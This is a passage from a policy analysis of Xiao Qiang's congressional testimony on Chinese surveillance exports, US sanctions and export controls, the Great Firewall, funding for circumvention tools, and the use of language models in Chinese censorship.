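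His proposals were narrower than some members wanted. Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican, called China a "mortal enemy", compared investing there to investing in Nazi Germany, and said that all investment should stop. Xiao said that his "expertise is not global economy" and that he was not qualified to recommend a blanket ban. He preferred measures against companies with a crucial role in repression, and said sanctions should also cover scientists such as Fang.

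Fang's case is a good test of that idea. Sanctions on CEIEC did not cover Geedge, because the two companies have different owners. Sanctions on Fang himself would apply wherever he worked, but they would not automatically block Geedge unless he owned at least half of it. A scientist whose career is in China may also have little to lose in the United States.

The leak gives more support to the recommendation on research institutions. InterSecLab, a digital security research group that analysed the files, describes Geedge as linked to Mesalab, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If the same people produce the research and the product, a measure aimed only at the company misses part of the operation. It is hard to decide how much of an institution to blacklist, however, because the academy also employs many scientists whose work has nothing to do with censorship.

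### What Washington did

The US government adopted several measures close to what Xiao had asked for. Some were already in preparation when he testified, so the timing does not show that he caused them.

| Date | Department | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Commerce | Put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii |
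| July 2020 | Treasury | Froze the US assets of Xinjiang's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, and of the region's police |
| November 2020 | Treasury | Froze CEIEC's US assets |
| 2021 | Treasury | Barred Americans from buying shares in surveillance companies including Hikvision and SenseTime |
| October 2022 | Commerce | Required licences to send China advanced AI chips and certain chipmaking equipment |
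| July 2024 | Commerce | Proposed new controls on facial recognition systems and on exports to foreign police and security services |
| January 2025 | Treasury | Began enforcing a ban on American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI for mass surveillance |

The October 2019 listings came four months after Xiao's Senate testimony and were the first large step against the surveillance industry as a group. They applied only to named organisations, so they were much narrower than a policy covering the "entire" industry.

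Two rules that the Commerce Department proposed in July 2024, within days of the House hearing, would have gone further. One would have required a licence to export facial recognition systems designed to scan crowds. The other would have restricted a wide range of exports to police and security services in China and certain other countries, whether or not the buyer was on a list. The second fits Xiao's 2019 request better than listing companies one at a time, because a police force could not avoid the rule by buying through a new company. But Commerce had not finalised either rule when President Biden left office in January 2025.

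The investment rule that took effect that month comes closest to what Xiao recommended in 2024, because whether it applies depends on what a company's technology is for. It is narrower than his recommendation, though, and may not cover firms that make ordinary cameras or filtering equipment without developing AI.

Chip policy has since loosened in one important respect. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip that the rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers. Krishnamoorthi had already accused the administration of failing to respond to Chinese repression with enough urgency. A report by the Select Committee's Democrats made this case in November, according to the journalist Sam Cooper's *Fear or Freedom* (2025).

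### How much the controls can achieve

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese foreign policy, has argued since 2019 that Americans should describe the threat from China more precisely. In her view, Beijing wants a world safe for its own system, which is different from trying to turn other countries into copies of China. Foreign governments also have their own reasons to buy surveillance technology. If Washington treats every sale as part of an ideological campaign, it may exaggerate the danger and alienate the countries it needs to persuade.

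The Geedge files partly support her. Company technicians showed Myanmar's officials how to block VPNs and limit YouTube to meet the officials' own requirements, so the junta knew what it wanted. But the Chinese state also played a part. Fang himself has said that Geedge was founded in response to Beijing's policy of encouraging companies to expand abroad, so the company may have been seeking profit while also serving the government's foreign policy.

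Xiao had also argued for precision in 2019, when he warned the senators against describing relations with China as a "clash of civilizations". He said the conflict was between democracy and one-party dictatorship, and that Taiwan showed a Chinese society could be democratic. He feared that the wrong description would isolate the United States from its friends. He might answer Weiss that he objects to a political system, not to everything China sells. But he often lists cables and data centres alongside censorship systems, which blurs the distinction she wants.

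If demand drives the trade, cutting off one supplier may only send the buyer to another. Zack Cooper told the committee that the United States had little leverage over firmly autocratic countries such as Venezuela and Cuba, which could probably get around sanctions. He favoured starting with countries that had not yet committed, explaining to them what they were buying, and in some cases helping pay for a cheaper alternative to subsidised Chinese equipment.

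There is also good reason to doubt that being on an American list hurts a company much. At the hearing Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said that the lists naming Huawei and Hikvision had "little or no effect" on their operations. Hikvision reported that its annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the listing, but the listing plainly did not cripple it. Dahua was selling cameras in Myanmar in late 2022, three years after Commerce put it on the Entity List, which does nothing to prevent such sales.

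Zack Cooper said full blocking sanctions would be different because a company cut off from banks would find it "effectively impossible" to operate. He blamed the Treasury's reluctance to use such sanctions against China. But they may not have stopped CEIEC, which the Treasury put under blocking sanctions in 2020. By 2024, Justice For Myanmar was reporting that CEIEC had a registered branch in Myanmar and was involved in a surveillance project there. As a state-owned arms supplier, CEIEC may be able to manage without dollars or American customers. The same sanctions would probably do more harm to Hikvision, which has a large business abroad.

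Another objection is that China can make most of what its surveillance industry needs. Cameras generally do not require the most advanced chips, and Chinese companies design and produce many of the parts. Geedge supplied Myanmar with hardware assembled in China. Export controls also encourage Chinese buyers to replace American parts permanently, so controls that work at first may become less effective.

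But Chinese surveillance still relies partly on foreign technology. An Associated Press investigation in September 2025 found that American companies had sold Chinese police much of the technology used to build their surveillance systems. The House Democrats' report two months later made a similar point about American and allied companies. An investigation summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) also linked European firms to Geedge. One of them, the French electronics group Thales, replied that its product had "nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's software.

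Some of the remaining supply is legal. The chip rules were written mainly to control hardware exports, so a Chinese company that cannot import a restricted processor may still be able to rent time on one through a cloud service abroad. *China's Technogenocide* (Cota, Elkins et al., 2026), a student report published by the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs, still treated gaps in coverage as a central problem with the regulations in April 2026.

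The supply-chain strategy that Xiao proposed in 2019 is therefore most likely to work for advanced processors, which China has found hard to replace. It is much less likely to work for cameras and network filters, where targeting foreign buyers is more promising, particularly governments that have not yet signed a contract.

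## The 2024 testimony: circumvention tools and artificial intelligence

At the July 2024 House hearing where he recommended sanctions and investment limits, Xiao also returned to his oldest subject, how people in China get past the firewall. He asked Congress for much more money to help them and for a new kind of tool, generative AI that neither Beijing nor a large company controls.

### How the border firewall works

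Xiao told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that China's Great Firewall consists of institutions as well as hardware and software. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs it and reports to a party commission led by Xi Jinping.

According to the transcript, Xiao said the Cyberspace Administration had managed the firewall directly "since 2008". That can't be right, because even the agency's forerunner was not set up until 2011. He probably meant 2018, when a party reorganisation moved the technical centre behind the filters from the industry ministry to the agency.

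The firewall can block a site in several ways. When a user types in a web address, the computer looks up the site's numerical address on a directory server. If the name is on the blocklist, the firewall sends a false reply before the real one arrives. It can also block the numerical address itself, or cut the connection when it finds a banned name in the first data sent.

Estimates of how many sites are blocked vary widely. After the hearing, MeriTalk attributed to Xiao a figure of 1,382 blocked websites, which was his lab's count from 2017. Emile Dirks (2024) of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab testified that GFWatch, a monitoring platform built by researchers at Berkeley and three other institutions, had found more than 640,000 blocked domains since March 2020.

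The two figures are compatible. Xiao's lab tested only the 10,000 most visited sites and found that China blocked about 14 percent of them. GFWatch tests hundreds of millions of domain names, most of them obscure, and its total includes every one it has ever found blocked. One website can also have many domains. Xiao's figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user would miss, although it was seven years old by the time of the hearing.

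To block a VPN, the firewall first has to find its server. Xiao mentioned one method, active probing. When traffic to a foreign server looks suspicious, the firewall's own machines send that server test messages, sometimes copied from the user's traffic. If the server responds as a circumvention server would, the firewall blocks it. Developers have responded by building servers that ignore unrecognized clients or behave like ordinary websites.

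In 2023, Mingshi Wu and colleagues showed that the firewall had begun blocking some encrypted traffic just because it looked too random, without first probing the server. Human Rights in China, which Xiao once ran, reports in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that leaked documents indicate the firewall has also become much better at identifying particular VPNs.

Xiao also said that the government supplies its own VPNs to a large number of users. He said these let people search X, for example, but not open Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, and allow the state to monitor what users do. He did not name any products or say how many people use them. Tuber, a Chinese browser, partly fits his description. In 2020 it briefly offered filtered access to YouTube and Google to users who registered a phone number, but it was a commercial product.

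People who teach others to get past the firewall face much greater risks than most users. Ruan Xiaohuan, a cybersecurity specialist, started an anonymous blog called ProgramThink in 2009, where he explained how to evade censorship, criticised the party and dared the authorities to catch him. Shanghai police arrested him in May 2021, and in February 2023 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for "inciting subversion of state power". His case is weak evidence of what happens to people who only use a VPN, because the charge was political.

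Xiao asked members of Congress to nominate Ruan for the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, together with Peng Lifa, who protested on Beijing's Sitong Bridge in October 2022. The prize went to the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado.

### Would the state survive without it?

John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, asked what would happen if the firewall disappeared and information flowed freely in China. Xiao replied that the People's Republic "will no longer exist given enough time". He compared the firewall to the Berlin Wall and said the party's legitimacy could not survive open debate about who had elected it.

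The prediction has no time limit, so no evidence could refute it. Moolenaar's question also combined two changes. If the border filter disappeared, Chinese platforms could still delete posts and the police could still arrest the people who wrote them. Xiao answered that domestic censorship depends on the border filter, because without it people could find the deleted material abroad.

Vietnam complicates Xiao's argument. Like China, it is a one-party communist state, but many of its people use Facebook and YouTube. The party has stayed in power, partly by pressing the platforms to remove posts and by jailing critics.

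At the same hearing, Nat Kretchun of the Open Technology Fund (OTF) gave another reason for doubt, arguing in his *Written Statement* (Kretchun, 2024) that China has replaced the global internet rather than just blocking parts of it. In his view, most people never reach the firewall. WeChat and other domestic platforms are well designed and full of content, so most users have no reason to leave them. Those who do want to leave struggle to learn how, because censors block discussion of circumvention tools, Chinese search engines leave out banned sites, and Apple and Google remove VPN apps from their Chinese stores.

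Kretchun's main evidence was an experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, published in 2019 as *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months from late 2015 and gave a randomly chosen group free access to a circumvention tool. They also temporarily encouraged some of these students to read blocked foreign news, including through quizzes with cash rewards.

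Free access alone had little effect. Nearly half of the students given access never used the tool, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. The students who received encouragement did read foreign news and kept reading it after the rewards stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy.

Most students given free access either did not use the tool or ignored the news it unblocked, which supports Kretchun. The effect of encouragement supports Xiao's belief that uncensored information can change people's minds. But Chen and Yang also found that students told their roommates little of what they learned. They calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many people gained access.

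The experiment could not test what would happen if everyone gained access at once. Friends, celebrities and businesses might then move to foreign platforms, giving people nonpolitical reasons to follow them. Xiao told the committee that China's separate online world would not "hold water" if the firewall came down. He may be right that Chinese platforms would lose their users, but that does not show that the state would fall. Xiao estimated that tens of millions of Chinese people already get around the firewall.

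### Money for circumvention

Xiao told the committee that countering the firewall "requires a much larger budget", but he named no sum in his spoken testimony. He said that the tools do not need especially advanced technology and that Chinese developers already make many of them inside China. The hard part, he said, is distributing them widely while the authorities pursue anyone who spreads them. Kretchun agreed that nobody had solved this "at scale".

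Kretchun wanted to design tools and news for smaller groups. His example was China's tens of millions of internal migrants, who lack full rights to services where they live and already search for information about those services. This approach costs more per user than unblocking the internet in Iran or Russia, but it fits the experiment's findings better than giving VPNs to everyone, because it starts with information people already want.

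According to the OTF, millions of people in China were already regular users of VPNs it supported, and about half of the Chinese digital audience of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia reached the broadcasters through these VPNs.

Congress had set aside at least $43.5 million for internet freedom programmes in fiscal 2024 and kept funding at that level in 2025, according to the Open Technology Fund's *Complaint* (2025). The money is for programmes worldwide, not just for China.

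On 15 March 2025 the OTF's parent, the U.S. Agency for Global Media, ended the OTF's grant, citing new priorities after an executive order. The OTF sued five days later. The agency withdrew the termination but then held back the payments for April, May and June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. In June Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to pay.

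A second order in November covered nearly $20 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Fund Succeeds in Bid for US Agency's Payments* (2025). In March 2026, Lamberth ruled that the agency had acted unlawfully and that the OTF must receive the full $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026). Both sides confirmed in July that the OTF had received its 2025 funding, almost ten months after that fiscal year ended. The lawsuit restored the old budget but did not bring the increase Xiao had asked for.

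Congress has also cut funding for news that people might read once they get past the firewall. It funded the parent agency again for fiscal 2026 but reduced Voice of America's budget from $260 million to $200 million, according to The Washington Times (2026). Kretchun had told the committee that circumvention tools would succeed only alongside good reporting aimed at Chinese readers.

In January 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law with harsher penalties for people who make or supply circumvention tools. Nie (2026) examines it article by article in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*. The draft covers software "having the function of evading supervision systems", so the police would not have to prove that anyone intended a crime. Police could fine makers and suppliers up to 500,000 yuan (about $72,500), even those who earned nothing from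 the tools, and in serious cases detain them for up to 15 days without a court hearing.

Nie reads the draft as a blanket ban on VPNs. That reading may be too broad, because the text forbids "illegal" production and use, which could leave room for the licensed services that companies rely on. Nie expected the law to pass by late 2027. The law would make distribution, the hardest part of the problem, more dangerous. The US can fund servers abroad, but it can't protect someone in China who passes a tool on to friends.

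### Whether AI favours the censors

Xiao called the latest stage of the contest "The Emperor Got AI", a reference to *Star Wars*. He argued that AI tends to strengthen centralised autocracies rather than democracies because it depends on collecting huge amounts of data in one place.

Research on facial recognition supports him. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues, found that Chinese local authorities bought more of this technology after unrest and that the purchases helped suppress later protests. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more new products.

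The argument fits language models less well. Private companies can collect most of the training text without a government's help. American companies still make the strongest models, though a government can censor with a weaker one.

Censorship has traditionally taken a lot of labour. Xiao told the committee that one contractor, Beyondsoft, employed more than 8,000 people for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that WeChat, Weibo and the video app Douyin turned to AI systems that analyse language and images as the number of users grew past a billion. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, also covers the use of language models to monitor opinion in ethnic minority languages.

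A leak in March 2025 showed how a language model could do a censor's work. The news site TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found about 133,000 pieces of Chinese text on an unsecured server, with instructions for a model to flag sensitive material. The texts included complaints about corrupt police and an old saying, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which can hint that a ruler's supporters will desert him.

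Xiao told TechCrunch that the data was "clear evidence" that the Chinese state or its affiliates wanted to use language models for repression, and that such a system would be much more efficient and precise than keyword filters and human reviewers. He is probably right about precision. A keyword filter would miss the saying about the monkeys because it contains no banned words, while a language model can recognise what it means. The puns and coded terms that Xiao described in 2011 would therefore protect users less. However, the leak did not show who had built the system, whether anyone was using it or how often it made mistakes.

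Censorship can also mislead the rulers who rely on it. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that autocrats already hear too little bad news and that AI can make this worse. If officials judge public opinion with software trained on censored speech, they may mistake people's silence for support.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea with data on Chinese censorship in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The more repression there had been, the less accurately AI identified material to censor, because people had become more guarded and the training data contained less information. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people suddenly wrote what they thought. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped.

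The party has some protection against this, because platforms can keep a record of posts they delete and officials have long received internal reports that the public can't see. Leaders can use these sources to learn about criticism that censors removed, but not about criticism that people were too afraid to write down. AI may therefore work well for silencing known complaints but leave the party poorly prepared for new ones.

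### What Chinese models are trained to say

Xiao gave patriotism as an example. He said, without citing any tests, that ChatGPT distinguishes love of one's country from love of its government, while Chinese models treat China, the party, the culture and the people as the same thing.

Later tests support his broader point that Chinese models give different political answers. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent of them and Baidu's 32 percent, while the OpenAI and Meta models refused fewer than 3 percent. In September 2025, a US government testing centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. Neither study directly tested whether the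 models treat the party and the country as the same thing.

The cause of the censorship matters to anyone hoping to undo it. Xiao blamed both the training data and the later supervised training, in which developers correct a model's answers. Kretchun was more worried about the data. If censors have removed a subject from the Chinese internet, a model trained only on what remains may never learn about it. Zack Cooper told the committee that Chinese-language sites had fallen from 4.3 to 1.3 percent of the world's websites in about a decade.

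Much of DeepSeek's censorship seems to have come from the later stages of training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model on about 300 censored topics and released a version that would discuss them. Retraining may not remove subtler bias, but it is far cheaper than building a new model.

### Decentralised AI tools

Xiao told the committee that large American companies controlled the leading AI tools and that Chinese companies had to censor theirs. He thought a decentralised alternative could meet a demand that Chinese models could not. The closest thing available is an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers once they have downloaded it, so their questions never cross the border, where the firewall could inspect them.

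Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026), a reposted opinion piece, makes a similar case for chatbots in general. It argues that the firewall works by controlling channels such as websites and search results, while a chatbot influences people in private conversations. But the company running an online chatbot can read those conversations, and a Chinese company can be made to censor them. The argument is much stronger for a model that runs on the user's own machine.

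The strongest open-weight models now come from China, which complicates Xiao's proposal. Beijing promotes open-source AI. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, examines Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and warns that Chinese models could become a "Trojan horse" for propaganda abroad. But anyone can retrain these models, so Chinese companies may also be supplying the basis for the uncensored tools Xiao wanted.

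Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* interprets state media's alarm over "AI poisoning", the manipulation of the answers AI search tools give, as a sign that the authorities worry about losing control of AI. Some of the alarm may simply be about dishonest advertising.

A local model would help most with subjects such as the 1989 killings, which are well documented outside China. It would have no information about a protest from the day before unless it could also reach uncensored news, so it can't replace a VPN. The most powerful models also need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to use smaller, less reliable ones. Users would still have to find the software and want to ask it about politics, the same two obstacles that Kretchun described for VPNs.
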